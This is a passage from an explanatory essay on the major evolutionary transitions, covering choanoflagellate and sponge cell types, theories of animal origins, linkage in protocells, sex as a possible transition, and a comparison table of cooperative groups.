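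### Evidence about origins and evidence about maintenance

None of the three ants refutes the claim that worker castes originate in families. Suarez and Goodisman (2021), in *Non-kin Cooperation in Ants*, consider single-queen colonies the likely ancestral condition for ants, bees and wasps with worker castes. The ancestors of these ants would therefore have had workers long before supercolonies, chimeric males or cloned fathers appeared. Boomsma's argument that such transitions begin only in closed groups also concerns origins. Fused *Botryllus* colonies depart from clonality even more clearly, because each partner began as a clone and the next generation starts again from single larvae.

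Argentine ants show that sterile workers can persist for a time when nestmates are unrelated, but it is harder to say for how long. In the tawny crazy ant, the loss of relatedness between nestmates seems recent. *Supercolonial structure of invasive populations of the tawny crazy ant Nylanderia fulva* reports nestmate relatedness of 0.29 to 0.86 in the native range and zero in the introduced range. Workers in the introduced range may still be cooperating only because selection has not had time to change them. Native Argentine ants are better evidence that sterile workers can persist in the long term, but if competition between supercolonies sustains their altruism, relatedness at that larger scale still matters.

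Other groups of non-relatives break down quickly. Unrelated ant queens often start nests together because a queen alone is unlikely to succeed, with a chance below 1 per cent in many species according to Suarez and Goodisman. In many of these groups, the queens fight once the first workers emerge until only one survives, and the colony then becomes an ordinary family.

*M. ibericus* may be decaying more slowly. The cloned *M. structor* males have about a fifth of the genetic diversity of their wild relatives and twice their ratio of protein-changing to silent variation, a sign that harmful mutations are accumulating. Juvé and colleagues found no hybrids between the cloned and wild lineages, so the clones seem to have no way to repair their genomes by exchanging DNA, a problem they share with *Buchnera*. Queens living near wild *M. structor* can still use wild sperm, but those in Sicily cannot.

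Biologists can also infer little about how often mixing is fatal from the survival of a few mixed groups. As Bourke points out, they cannot count the lineages that internal conflict drove to extinction.

Magnetotactic bacteria are the only one of these cases that might bear on origins. Their cells stay together after division, so the first consortia were probably clones that became mixed later, but nobody has tested this. Schaible and colleagues mention similar freshwater bacteria in the same family that lack magnetic crystals. If the earliest branches of the family are clonal, the mixing evolved later, as it did in the ants. If they are all mixed, the case against a clonal origin is stronger, though the original clonal forms might have died out.

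## Single-celled relatives of animals

Biologists know far more about the relatives of animals than about those of magnetotactic bacteria. Choanoflagellates, the closest relatives of animals, are single-celled organisms that live in water and eat bacteria. Each has a whip-like tail, called a flagellum, inside a collar of fine projections that traps the bacteria. More distant relatives include the filastereans, such as the amoeba *Capsaspora owczarzaki*, and the ichthyosporeans, many of which are parasites of animals.

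None of these organisms is an ancestor of animals, and all have kept evolving since their lineages split from the animal lineage. But a trait that several of them share may come from a common ancestor. Biologists use such traits to infer how the first animals formed groups and how their cells came to specialise. The origin of specialised cells matters for Queller's table, in which fraternal groups gain from size first and divide labour later.

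### Three life cycles

In the choanoflagellate *Salpingoeca rosetta*, one cell divides several times and its daughters stay attached, forming a ball called a rosette. *The rosetteless gene controls development in the choanoflagellate S. rosetta* compares this to the earliest stages of embryos in marine invertebrates. A rosette is therefore a clonal group. *S. rosetta* can also live as single cells.

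*Capsaspora* forms groups by aggregation. According to *Multicellularity*, it feeds as a single amoeba that crawls on thin projections. When food runs out, some cells withdraw their projections and become dormant cysts. Others gather at random into a clump and secrete a matrix that holds them together. The clump can later break up into cysts. *Regulated aggregative multicellularity in a close unicellular relative of metazoa* reports that during aggregation *Capsaspora* increases the activity of genes related to those that build animal tissues.

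In the ichthyosporean *Sphaeroforma arctica*, the nucleus divides repeatedly while the cell stays whole, and the cell then splits into many cells at once. These cells briefly form a layer resembling the sheets of cells that line animal organs, and then they separate. The group is clonal because all its cells descend from one founder, but the cells form only after the nuclear divisions. Fruit fly embryos begin in a similar way.

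### Two accounts of animal cell types

In 1874 Ernst Haeckel proposed that the first animal was a hollow ball of identical cells. He thought that part of the ball later folded inwards to make a gut, and that the inner and outer cells became different. In later versions of the theory, the ball's cells had flagella and resembled choanoflagellates. In all versions, the cells formed a group before they differentiated into types.

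Alexey Zakhvatkin reversed the order in 1949. He suggested that the ancestor of animals was a single-celled organism with a complicated life cycle:

1. Cells lived on the seabed, where they fed, grew and divided in alternation.
2. Some cells then grew very large without dividing.
3. Each large cell divided repeatedly without feeding or growing, and so produced many small swimming cells.
4. The swimming cells dispersed, settled and became feeding cells again.

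Animals arose when cells at two of these stages stopped separating. The feeding cells formed a body on the seabed, and the swimming cells formed a larva. Haeckel's ball therefore existed only as a larva.

Mikhailov, Konstantinova and colleagues (2009), in *The origin of Metazoa*, revived this theory. They described the origin of animals as a change from temporal differentiation, in which one cell lineage takes on different cell types in turn over its life cycle, to spatial differentiation, in which different cell types exist side by side in one group. On this account, animals got their first cell types by co-opting existing ones and did not have to invent them.

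The argument relies largely on genetic evidence. Mikhailov and colleagues list several genes for cell adhesion and specialisation that occur in single-celled relatives of animals, though biologists had thought them unique to animals. *Capsaspora* has genes from two families that control development in animals, T-box and NF-kappa B, which the choanoflagellate *Monosiga brevicollis* lacks. Mikhailov and colleagues infer that choanoflagellates lost these genes and once had more complex life cycles. Choanoflagellates would then be a poor guide to the ancestor.

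However, a gene can be older than its present function. For example, a protein that sticks animal cells together might catch bacteria in a choanoflagellate. Some choanoflagellate proteins can still do the job of their animal counterparts when put in animal cells. *The evolution of multicellularity and cell differentiation symposium* reports that a choanoflagellate version of Sox, a protein that helps keep animal stem cells unspecialised, can turn mouse cells into stem cells. That ability evidently predates animals, but the experiment doesn't show what the protein does in a choanoflagellate.

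### Size or specialisation first

Haeckel's account fits Queller's table well. A ball of identical cells has no division of labour, so any initial advantage must come from size. On Zakhvatkin's account, the first groups could have divided labour almost at once, but Queller lists division of labour as the initial advantage of egalitarian transitions.

Suppose a cell has two jobs that require different forms. It spends four hours on each job and an hour on each change of form, so it works for eight hours out of ten. If two cells each keep to one job and share the results, both can work for all ten hours, a gain of 25 per cent. If they stay together but both keep switching, they gain nothing, so the advantage comes entirely from specialisation, and two cells are enough to get it.

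A single cell also cannot do some tasks at the same time. The choanoflagellate *Choanoeca flexa* withdraws its flagellum when it divides, so a solitary cell cannot swim during division. In a group, some cells could swim while others divided.

Only the fraternal column's rows on the initial advantage and the greatest hurdle are in doubt. A cell that switches between types can leave descendants whatever its current type, but a cell that feeds the group permanently may leave none. Selection can favour that sacrifice in a clone as long as b > c, whether the feeding type is new or ancient. Epigenesis also remains the means of increasing complexity, because cells with the same genes still develop into different types.

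Ancient cell types do not prove that specialisation was the first advantage of living in groups. Cells might have formed groups to avoid being eaten, all switched type at the same time for a long period, and divided labour only later. Mikhailov and colleagues propose a scenario with both kinds of advantage. In it, bodies on the seabed filter water better with several cell types, while larvae benefit from size, because a larger larva is harder to eat and brings more cells to a new site.

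### Sponge cells

Sponges pump water through their bodies with choanocytes, feeding cells that look much like choanoflagellates. Many biologists have taken this resemblance as a sign that the first animals were colonies of such cells. If so, choanocytes and choanoflagellates might still use their genes in similar ways.

Sogabe, Hatleberg and colleagues (2019), in *Pluripotency and the origin of animal multicellularity*, tested this in the sponge *Amphimedon queenslandica*. They picked out three types of cell by hand: choanocytes; pinacocytes, which cover the sponge and line its canals; and archeocytes, stem cells that can become other types. They froze the cells within 15 minutes of taking the sponge apart, to limit changes in gene activity, and sequenced RNA from 10 samples of choanocytes, 15 of archeocytes and 6 of pinacocytes. They compared gene activity in these cells with gene activity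 at different life stages of *S. rosetta*, *Capsaspora* and an ichthyosporean.

Choanocytes did not significantly resemble any of the three single-celled relatives at any stage. Archeocytes resembled the colonies of *S. rosetta* and the multinucleate stage of the ichthyosporean. Archeocytes also relied more on old genes. Of the genes that were especially active in archeocytes, 62 per cent are older than the split between animals and choanoflagellates, compared with 28 per cent of all the sponge's genes.

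The team also used a dye to label choanocytes in three-day-old sponges and followed the cells for a day. Within four hours many had turned into archeocytes, without having to divide first. Two hours later, some of these had become pinacocytes. Sogabe and colleagues conclude that the first animal cells could probably move between several states, as stem cells do.

This is stronger evidence against the older account than for the newer one. Archeocytes resemble the single-celled relatives partly because they are actively dividing and making proteins, and all living things share ancient genes for those tasks. Any rapidly dividing cell might show some of the same pattern. Sogabe and colleagues also looked for a set of control genes that worked together in both the sponge and its single-celled relatives, and found none.

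*Germline-related molecular phenotype in Metazoa* reports similar results on gene age for a second sponge species. But not all sponges have archeocytes. *Oscarella lobularis (Homoscleromorpha, Porifera) Regeneration* notes that *O. lobularis* has none, and that in calcareous sponges the choanocytes are the main cells that can become other types. Cells that can change type are therefore more widespread among sponges than archeocytes are.

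### Choanoflagellates under pressure

Choanoflagellates had seemed to lack crawling cells, a basic animal cell type that animals use to heal wounds and fight infection. Brunet, Albert and colleagues (2021), in *A flagellate-to-amoeboid switch in the closest living relatives of animals*, found by accident that *S. rosetta* can form them. They then squeezed cells between surfaces a set distance apart. Cells in gaps of 4 micrometres or more kept their normal form. In gaps of less than 3 micrometres, cells began to push out rounded bulges within seconds. In gaps of 2 micrometres or less, most also withdrew their flagellum within minutes and grew it back once released.

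The change helps cells escape from tight spaces. When Brunet and colleagues trapped cells in a tight space next to a roomier one, nearly all those within 5 micrometres of the edge crawled out. Almost none did after treatment with a drug that blocks myosin, the protein that also contracts animal muscles. Five of six other choanoflagellate species also produced bulges when squeezed. Brunet and colleagues infer that the common ancestor of choanoflagellates and animals could switch between swimming and crawling forms, and that animals later turned this response to stress into separate cell types.

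Brunet and colleagues' result weakens the claim that choanoflagellates have only simple life cycles, but the switch differs from animal differentiation. It takes minutes and still works when a drug stops cells from reading their genes, whereas sponge cells take hours to change type and probably have to switch genes on and off. The two forms may be ancient even if the machinery that keeps a cell in one of them for long periods evolved later. The researchers also cannot fully rule out independent origins, because the proteins involved have other uses, such as pinching a dividing cell in two.

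### A colony that resembles an embryo

*S. rosetta* cells change form and then change back, which is temporal differentiation. *A multicellular developmental program in a close animal relative* (Olivetta, Bhickta and colleagues, 2024) reports spatial differentiation in *Chromosphaera perkinsii*, an ichthyosporean from shallow marine sediment in Hawaii.

A *C. perkinsii* cell grows for about 65 hours without dividing. It then divides repeatedly without growing, as a fertilised animal egg does, and forms a colony that can exceed 500 cells. The first division is unequal, with one daughter about 1.3 times the volume of the other. The larger one divides first, so the colony briefly has three cells. After about 30 hours the colony breaks up and releases some cells with flagella and some without. The colony lasts for about a third of the life cycle, compared with 2 per cent for the cell layer in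 *Sphaeroforma*.

At least two cell types exist side by side in one clonal colony. Olivetta and colleagues stained colonies at 78, 84 and 96 hours and examined them under a microscope after physically enlarging them. Flagellated cells were already present inside, often in clusters, and never made up more than half of a colony. If cells had grown their flagella only after release, this would have been another case of temporal differentiation.

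This closely matches Zakhvatkin's theory. In 2009, Mikhailov and colleagues argued against Haeckel that the group stages of animals' relatives never looked like a hollow ball, but *C. perkinsii* colonies sometimes do. However, the ball is temporary and seems to live on stored food. It also produces swimming cells, as the ancestor in Zakhvatkin's theory did before those cells began to stay together.

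It is less clear whether the colony divides labour. A wall surrounds it, and there is no evidence yet that the flagellated cells help the others before leaving. They may only be preparing to disperse. A colony can therefore contain different cell types without gaining the advantage of specialisation that would challenge Queller's table.

Olivetta and colleagues found some similarities in gene activity between *C. perkinsii* and early embryos of a comb jelly, a sponge and a sea anemone. They leave open whether the developmental programme was inherited from a common ancestor with animals, which lived about a billion years ago, or evolved separately. *Sphaeroforma* belongs to the same group as *C. perkinsii* but develops quite differently, so development in at least one of them has changed a great deal since their own common ancestor.

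### Sheets that form in two ways

Until recently, every choanoflagellate known to form groups did so by division. Ros-Rocher, Reyes-Rivera and colleagues (2026), in *Clonal-aggregative multicellularity tuned by salinity in a choanoflagellate*, describe an exception, *Choanoeca flexa*. It lives on the Caribbean island of Curaçao, in pools of seawater that dry out and refill. Its cells join by their collars into a curved sheet one cell thick. When the light fades, the sheet turns inside out, which switches it between feeding and swimming.

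The researchers filmed single cells dividing every eight to ten hours and forming sheets from their daughter cells. When they shook sheets apart, the loose cells formed pairs within minutes, and clumps rearranged themselves into regular sheets within a day. The sheets averaged about 50 cells, but division could have produced no more than 16 in that time. Cells dyed in two colours formed mixed sheets, and cells still joined when a drug blocked division. Dead cells did not join even when shaken together, so living cells do more than stick to whatever they touch.

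Salinity and crowding determine which process contributes more. The table gives salinity in parts per thousand (ppt); ordinary seawater is about 35.

| Conditions | What the cells do | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 35 ppt, few cells | Divide, but rarely meet | Clonal sheets |
| 35 ppt, moderate numbers | Divide and join | Mixed sheets |
| 35 ppt, crowded | Mostly join, perhaps because food runs short | Mostly aggregative sheets |
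| 70 ppt | Join but do not divide | Purely aggregative sheets |
| About 105 ppt and above | Mostly separate and become cysts | Single cells |

The field evidence is consistent with the last row. Ros-Rocher and colleagues surveyed 150 pools and found sheets in 24. The average salinity was 62 ppt in those pools and 146 ppt in the others. Soil from two of six dried-out pools produced new sheets when the researchers added seawater. In the laboratory, cysts survived drying, but intact sheets did not. After rewetting, the cells re-formed sheets both by dividing and by joining together.

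The sheets also provide evidence on Queller's initial advantage. Each cell in a sheet caught more than twice as many bacteria as a single cell did, and sheets formed only by cells joining together had a similar advantage. Ros-Rocher and colleagues do not attribute this to specialised cells, so it looks like an economy of scale. The advantage may not extend to other choanoflagellates, because similar tests on *S. rosetta* have given conflicting results.

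### Clonal, aggregative or both

Many *C. flexa* sheets are either clonal or aggregative, though the species as a whole is neither. A sheet that grows from one cell in a sparse pool is clonal, and one that forms at a salinity of 70 ppt is aggregative. Other sheets may start from one cell, take in cells from outside and keep growing by division. As with biofilms, describing these sheets requires stating how much each process contributed.

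Sheets formed purely by aggregation had the same size, shape and response to darkness as sheets grown under conditions that favour division, so a biologist could not tell from a wild sheet's appearance how it had formed.

The way a sheet forms does not determine how related its cells are either. If one cyst repopulates a pool, every sheet there is a clone, even if its cells swam together. If a pool instead contains two unrelated clones in equal numbers that mix freely, average relatedness is 1 in clonal sheets and 1/2 in aggregative ones. If half the sheets form each way, the overall average is 0.75, and helping that occurs in both kinds of sheet can spread only if the benefit to recipients is more than 1.33 times the fitness the helper loses (b/c > 1.33).

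Nobody has measured relatedness in wild sheets. Ros-Rocher and colleagues sequenced three strains, each grown from a single wild sheet, and found no more diversity within each strain than in cultures grown from one cell. The original sheets may have been clones, or the strains may have lost diversity in the laboratory. The three strains came from different pools and were genetically distinct. When the researchers mixed them in pairs, strains 1 and 2 mostly kept apart, but both joined freely with strain 3. Kin recognition therefore separates some genetically distinct strains but not others. The isolation of the pools may do more than kin recognition to keep relatives together, as patchy growth does in slime moulds.

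The cells in a *C. flexa* sheet are alike, which fits Queller's criteria for a fraternal transition, but kinship controls conflict only in some sheets. No major transition has taken place, because the cells can live and divide alone. *C. flexa* is therefore not a counterexample to the comparison by Fisher, Cornwallis and West, in which it would count as potentially non-clonal and facultative.

### Whether the flexibility is ancestral

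The evidence for an ancestor with several cell forms is stronger than the evidence for one that formed groups in two ways. Swimming and crawling forms occur in several lineages closely related to animals. *Insights into the origin of metazoan multicellularity from predatory unicellular relatives* describes three species from two distantly related genera, *Syssomonas* and *Pigoraptor*, that all have a flagellated stage, extend temporary projections, make cysts and form small clumps. It suggests that this variety may be ancestral. The less common forms appeared only after two years in culture, so other species may have unseen forms too.

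Group formation is harder to reconstruct. Among animals, *S. rosetta*, *C. flexa* and *Capsaspora*, aggregation could have been present in the common ancestor and then lost in both animals and *S. rosetta*, or absent and then gained in both *C. flexa* and *Capsaspora*. Each history requires two changes, so these four lineages do not show which is correct. The clumps of *Syssomonas* are evidence for an aggregating ancestor, whereas *Sphaeroforma* and *Chromosphaera*, which form groups from one cell, are evidence against it.

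Ros-Rocher and colleagues accept that *C. flexa* might have evolved its mixed method independently, as an adaptation to pools that change quickly. One of them, Thibaut Brunet, told the Institut Pasteur that an origin of animals from clonal colonies is "still possible, but it is no longer the only option".

*Endocytosed lipids induce cell aggregation via filopodia retraction in a close relative* points out that sponges and hydras can regenerate whole bodies from cells that come together, but it is unclear which parts of this process animals and *Capsaspora* inherited from a common ancestor. If the ancestor used both division and aggregation, animals kept division as the normal way to start a body and aggregation for tasks such as regeneration. That would fit Tarnita and colleagues' view that staying together must eventually replace coming together.

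## Chromosomes and sexual reproduction

The single-celled ancestors of animals arose through earlier transitions. Their genes were on chromosomes, their cells had mitochondria, and they almost certainly had sex. Queller's table and later lecture slides list all three unions as egalitarian. Host and mitochondrion are the standard example of the class, but genes and mates are less obvious members.

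Genes on a chromosome do different jobs, so one cannot replace another, and a dividing cell copies them all. A male and a female cannot replace each other either, and both pass on their genes. Neither union has sterile members. Both unions therefore look egalitarian in the rows on units and reproductive division of labour, but they are harder to classify in the rows on conflict and initial advantage.

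### Genes in protocells

The first genes were probably RNA molecules that carried information and sped up chemical reactions, as enzymes do today. A protocell is a hypothetical early cell, a membrane bubble with a few of these molecules loose inside it. It can grow only if it has every essential gene, so the genes depend on each other. But they also compete for the same raw materials, and a gene that copies faster crowds out the rest. Mutual dependence, which controls conflict in Queller's egalitarian column, does not prevent this, because the faster gene increases its share in every round of copying even if the protocell eventually fails as a result.

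The stochastic corrector model, which Szathmáry and László Demeter published in 1987, shows how selection among protocells can keep such genes in check. *Ecology and Evolution in the RNA World* describes how it works:

1. Genes of different kinds multiply independently inside a protocell, some faster than others.
2. The protocell's own growth depends on its mixture of genes, and it cannot reproduce if an essential kind is missing.
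3. When the number of molecules reaches a limit, the protocell splits and the molecules enter the two daughters at random.
4. By chance, some daughters have a better mixture than their parent had, and these grow and divide sooner.

Suppose a protocell starts with three copies each of genes A and B. Gene A replicates faster, so the protocell has eight As and four Bs when it divides. If each daughter receives six molecules at random, a given daughter has a 24 per cent chance of getting three of each. Its sister then has five As and one B, and grows more slowly. Random division thus restores the original balance in some protocells, and selection favours them.

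Selection among protocells can be strong because, as Szathmáry points out, each has only one parent and takes in no genes from its neighbours. A typical biofilm lacks both features. Protocells may still have been hard to start. *The dynamics of prebiotic take-off* reports that simulated protocells with few kinds of gene could start from a random pool of molecules, but larger systems survived only if their molecules came from communities that had already evolved together on mineral surfaces.

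### The advantage of linkage

The randomness that restores the balance also produces daughters that cannot live. Suppose a protocell has three copies of each of two essential genes when it divides, and each molecule is equally likely to enter either daughter. A given daughter gets no copy of gene A with probability (1/2)³ = 1/8, and the same is true of gene B, so it lacks at least one of the genes with probability 1 − (7/8)² ≈ 0.23. If each A is instead joined to a B in a chromosome, the daughter lacks an essential gene only if it receives none of the three chromosomes, which happens with probability 1/8.

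Biologists call such losses the assortment load. The table gives the percentage of daughters that lack at least one essential gene.

| Essential genes | 3 copies, unlinked | 3 copies, linked | 6 copies, unlinked | 6 copies, linked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 23 | 13 | 3 | 2 |
| 5 | 49 | 13 | 8 | 2 |
| 10 | 74 | 13 | 15 | 2 |
| 20 | 93 | 13 | 27 | 2 |

Without linkage, the load rises with every new gene. *The advantages and disadvantages of horizontal gene transfer* argues that a protocell with unlinked genes could hardly have had more than a handful of different genes. According to *Evolution of linkage and genome expansion in protocells* (Szilágyi, Kovács and colleagues, 2020), extra copies reduce the load but cause other problems. A useful mutation in one copy makes little difference among many unimproved copies, and more copies also mean more harmful mutations.

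A copying enzyme that moves at a constant speed takes twice as long to copy a two-gene chromosome as a single gene, so free genes multiply faster than chromosomes inside any protocell that contains both. Maynard Smith and Szathmáry argued in 1993 that linkage could spread anyway, because it reduces the assortment load and ends the competition between the linked genes. Each new copy of the chromosome includes one copy of each gene, so a gene can become more common only if its partners do too. Exceptions include transposons, which insert extra copies of themselves elsewhere in the genome.

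The early models of linkage covered only two genes and ignored harmful mutations. Szilágyi and colleagues simulated protocells with more genes, which could mutate, join, break apart and recombine. Chromosomes spread in every case they examined, although a chromosome with n genes took n times as long to copy as a free gene. With three essential genes, about half of all gene copies ended up on chromosomes with one gene of each kind, and another 21 per cent on chromosomes with two of each.

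Chromosomes could overcome the handicap of slower copying partly because they grew in steps. Two-gene chromosomes first replaced free genes, and then three-gene chromosomes replaced two-gene ones. A three-gene chromosome takes three times as long to copy as a free gene, but only 1.5 times as long as a two-gene chromosome. Very long chromosomes had a different disadvantage. If a protocell has only two chromosomes when it divides, half the time both enter the same daughter, and the other daughter dies because it has none.

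### A laboratory test

*Emergence of linkage between cooperative RNA replicators encoding replication and metabolic enzymes* (Ueda, Mizuuchi and Ichihashi, 2023) tested whether linkage would evolve in real molecules. The experiment used two RNAs that depended on each other. One coded for part of an enzyme that copies RNA, and the other for an enzyme that makes one of RNA's building blocks. The RNAs multiplied in water droplets suspended in oil. After each round, the researchers diluted the droplets with fresh ones and shook the mixture so that droplets fused and split.

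Some of the RNAs joined end to end. By round 79 of the second experiment, the linked molecules had their own pattern of mutations. For example, two mutations were each in 89 per cent of the linked clones but in fewer than 40 per cent of the free ones. RNAs that had only just joined would have had the same mutations as the free ones, so the linked molecules must have copied themselves for some time.

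The experiment also showed why genes might need protection from each other. Sometimes short parasitic RNAs appeared, which had lost their gene but could still use the enzymes encoded by other RNAs. Ueda and colleagues limited these parasites with occasional heavy dilution. In a control run without dilution, the parasites multiplied and both useful RNAs fell to undetectable levels.

The experiment shows that linked genes can arise and persist, but they did not take over. The linked RNA was less than a tenth as common as either free RNA. This is not strong evidence against the models, because the droplets mixed their contents in every round, whereas each model protocell has a single parent.

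### The individual that linkage serves

Division of labour, which Queller lists as the initial advantage of egalitarian transitions, was partly a result of linkage. Szathmáry explains that before chromosomes, genes for inefficient enzymes that could do several jobs had an advantage, because a daughter cell that lost one of them might still survive. Once a chromosome kept the genes together, each could specialise safely. *Early evolution of efficient enzymes and genome organization* finds the same effect in a simple model, and notes that any other mechanism that kept the genes together would also have allowed them to specialise.

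Szathmáry's revised list counts chromosomes as the last phase in the origin of protocells rather than as a separate transition. The genes had already formed a larger unit, the protocell, and linking them on chromosomes reduced the conflict inside it. On this view, the union of genes is still egalitarian, but the new individual is the cell.

### Duplicate genes

Many genes on a chromosome descend from one ancestral gene. In humans, for instance, the two kinds of protein chain in haemoglobin come from genes that began as duplicates. Szilágyi and colleagues found that duplicates can spread early, since many of the chromosomes in their study had two copies of every gene.

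Two newly duplicated genes are as alike and as closely related as two cells in a clone. Queller counts identical organelles in one cell as a fraternal group, so identical genes on one chromosome should count too. If one copy later mutates and gains a new function, the pair fits the egalitarian category because the genes' functions differ, and the fraternal category because they share an ancestor.

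Shared descent is a poor test of whether a chromosome is fraternal or egalitarian, because all genes might come from a few early molecules, just as host and mitochondrion share a distant ancestor. Kinship also does little to control conflict between genes on the same chromosome. Hamilton's rule applies when one unit can reproduce at another's expense, but neighbouring genes are normally copied together whether or not they are related. Functional difference is therefore the more useful test. A chromosome with several gene families is an egalitarian alliance that contains small fraternal groups, much as a cell contains many mitochondria.

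### The case for sex as a transition

In sexual reproduction, two cells with one set of chromosomes each fuse to form a zygote with two sets. Meiosis later halves the number. In animals the two cells are a large egg and a small sperm, but in many algae and fungi they are the same size, and biologists generally think sex began with cells of equal size. The original partners would then have been alike but unrelated, like ant queens that share a nest, with little division of labour between them.

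Maynard Smith and Szathmáry included sex because organisms that could once reproduce alone came to reproduce only as members of a sexual population. The biologist Richard Michod, in *Cooperation and conflict in the evolution of individuality* (2008), also lists the change "from asexual to sexual populations" among the transitions that produced new individuals. His fullest argument, from 2011, is about the reproductive pair, not the population. A female that needs a mate has no offspring without one, however many eggs she lays, and the number she has may depend as much on his qualities as on hers. Fitness therefore belongs to the pair, and Michod concluded that "the reproductive pair is the real evolutionary individual" in species that must reproduce sexually. He conceded that sex differs from other transitions in several ways. Bourke also counted sex as a transition in his 2011 book.

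### Mates as partners

*What are the major transitions?* (Herron, 2021) reports that Queller's 1997 review, which introduced the table, also pointed out how poorly sex fits among the major transitions. The table might best be read as showing what kind of transition sex would be if it counted as one.

Herron concludes that selection usually does not act on a mated pair as a unit. Each mate benefits from spreading its own alleles, so the two can disagree about how often to mate, with whom, how many eggs to lay and how much care to give, and some of these conflicts are deadly. Herron's strongest argument is that mates do not have the same fitness. They have equal numbers of offspring only if neither breeds with anyone else, and one can usually survive the other's death.

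Herron thinks some conflict between mates remains even under strict genetic monogamy, but that depends on how strict the monogamy is. If neither mate could ever breed again after losing the other, anything that reduced one's offspring would reduce the other's equally, which is why lifetime commitment matters so much in Boomsma's classification. Few species come close to that degree of monogamy.

Some anglerfish seem to be the best case for treating a mating pair as an individual. The male can be half a million times smaller than the female. He fuses with her permanently, their blood systems join, and he shrinks to little more than a gonad. Herron replies that their interests still differ, because a female often carries several males, while each male would do best by fathering all her young.

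Conflict between mates does not settle the question, since mitochondria and the nucleus also conflict. Szathmáry's more fundamental objection is that mating pairs do not produce mating pairs. Young anglerfish hatch separately, and each male has to find a female. A fused pair is as closely integrated as many symbioses, but its offspring do not inherit the partnership, just as squid do not inherit their luminous bacteria.

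Pairs do resemble their parent pairs in a limited sense, but individual inheritance fully explains the resemblance. Each new pair has only two parent pairs, so tall pairs tend to come from tall pairs. If a pair did well because the two mates suited each other, their son and daughter would each bring only half of that match to a new pair.

### The zygote and the population

The zygote is a better candidate for a new unit than the pair, because its two genomes are in one cell and each division copies both. The genomes share a fate as long as the body lives. They are also alike, since each has a version of almost every gene, though they usually come from unrelated parents.

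This union lasts for only part of the life cycle. Meiosis exchanges pieces between the two genomes and then separates them, so neither the combination nor either original genome survives intact. Szathmáry adds that a long phase with two genomes is an optional consequence of sex and evolved independently in several lineages. In many algae the zygote goes through meiosis almost at once, and the cells that feed and grow have one genome each. A whole animal body can also develop with one genome per cell, as it does in most male ants. An animal that grows from a zygote is an evolutionary individual, but so was its ancestor with one genome per cell.

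Sexual populations fit the wording of the definition surprisingly well, but they are not integrated units. Members of a species that can reproduce only by mating do reproduce only as parts of something larger, but so do flowering plants and their pollinators, which are not one individual. Populations also have no regular way of producing offspring populations, and their members compete for food and mates. Sexual lineages may well outlast asexual ones, which would help explain why sex is so common, but that would not make their populations integrated.

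### Fair meiosis and meiotic drive

Sex creates a conflict between alleles that asexual organisms mostly avoid. A cell with two genomes passes both to each daughter when it divides asexually, but meiosis gives each egg or sperm only one of the two alleles at any place in the genome, so the alleles compete to be passed on.

Fair meiosis limits this rivalry by giving each allele an equal chance of being passed on. Michod (1997) describes it as a form of policing that makes cooperation the way for genes to gain. If an animal has 100 offspring, each allele will be in 50 of them on average, and it can be in more only by helping the animal have more offspring.

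Meiotic drive violates this rule, because an allele gets into more than half of its carrier's offspring. Suppose a rare allele gets into 90 per cent of them but reduces their number from 100 to 60. The allele is now in 54 offspring instead of 50, so it spreads. A gene on another chromosome still gets into only half the offspring, so its expected number of copies falls from 50 to 30. With drive this strong, a rare allele can spread as long as it reduces its carrier's number of offspring by less than about 44 per cent.

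In the fruit fly *Drosophila melanogaster*, a group of genes called *Segregation Distorter* disables sperm that carry the other copy of its chromosome. The group contains a gene that causes the damage and a stretch of DNA that resists it. If recombination separated the two, the harmful gene could disable the sperm that carry it. Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory Press' *Conflict and Cooperation* notes that selfish elements often have several tightly linked components. So although linkage reduced conflict in protocells, it can also keep together genes that benefit at the expense of the rest of the genome.

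Drive puts most other genes at a disadvantage, so selection favours mutations elsewhere in the genome that suppress it. This helps explain why meiosis is usually fair. W. D. Hamilton showed in 1967 that an unsuppressed Y chromosome that got into all of a male's offspring could spread until the population died out for lack of females.

### The egalitarian class without sex

Szathmáry instead treats sex as part of the origin of eukaryotes. Sex probably arose at about the same time as the eukaryotic cell, perhaps from an older cycle in which cells fused, exchanged DNA and separated again. Some living archaea do something similar. Szathmáry suggests that selfish pieces of DNA from the mitochondrion invaded the host's genes and forced the cell to reorganise its genome. Such elements spread poorly without sex, because they cannot easily reach other lineages, so sex must have begun fairly early.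 It could then have helped maintain the new cell, partly by repairing the kind of genetic decay that affects *Buchnera*.

Queller leaves sex off his list of evolutionary transitions, but allows that a better account of eukaryotic origins might restore it. He still describes meiosis and cell fusion as variations on the egalitarian theme. Herron treats sex as an intermediate case, in which a new level of selection has emerged only partly or debatably.

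If sexual reproduction is excluded, the egalitarian class loses its most equal partners, since mates contribute equal shares of most genes. It also loses its only example in which the partners belong to one species and meet anew in each generation. The remaining members, genes in cells and organelles in their hosts, pass to the next generation together. Figs and fig wasps meet anew in each generation, as mates do, so it would be inconsistent to exclude them on that ground but include mates.

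If sexual reproduction is excluded, few egalitarian transitions remain. Genes joined in protocells more than three billion years ago and left no known intermediate forms, so most of the evidence on how egalitarian partners merge comes from one kind of union, in which a microbe lives inside another organism's cells. Fair meiosis would also become evidence of how an existing individual controls conflict among its own genes, not of how separate partners control their conflicts.

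## Other ways to classify the same cases

Most of the cases so far are hard because different features give different classifications. The table compares 16 cases, including some easy ones, on the features that have mattered most. A group counts as inherited if its combination of members passes to new groups.

| Case | Units | How the group forms | Inherited? | What limits conflict | Reproductive division of labour |
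|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Animal body | Like | Stays together | Yes | Kinship, single-cell bottleneck | Yes |
| Ant colony with one queen | Like | Stays together | Yes, through young queens | Kinship, policing | Yes |
| *Dictyostelium* fruiting body | Like | Comes together | Usually, since most are clones | Kinship | Yes |
| *Choanoeca flexa* sheet | Like | Both | Only if clonal | Kinship in some sheets | None known |
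| Magnetotactic consortium | Like | Stays together, may swap cells | Yes, by splitting | Dependence on the group; kinship unmeasured | None known |
| Fused *Botryllus* colony | Like | Clones fuse | No | Partial kinship | If one germ line takes over |
| Argentine ant supercolony | Like | Nests share members | Unclear | Perhaps competition between supercolonies | Yes |
| *Messor ibericus* colony | Unlike | Family with parents of two species | Partly | Dependence and kinship | Yes |
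| Multispecies biofilm | Unlike | Both | Rarely | Kinship among neighbours | Little |
| Genes on a chromosome | Unlike | Came together, now stay together | Yes | Joint copying | No |
| Aphid and *Buchnera* | Unlike | Came together, now stay together | Yes | Shared inheritance, dependence | No |
| Lichen | Unlike | Both | In fragments, not in spores | Unclear; perhaps fungal control | No |
| Squid and *V. fischeri* | Unlike | Comes together | No | Partner choice, sanctions | No |
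| Pea and rhizobia | Unlike | Comes together | No | Sanctions | Only among the rhizobia |
| Host and whole microbiome | Unlike | Both | Partly | Little | No |
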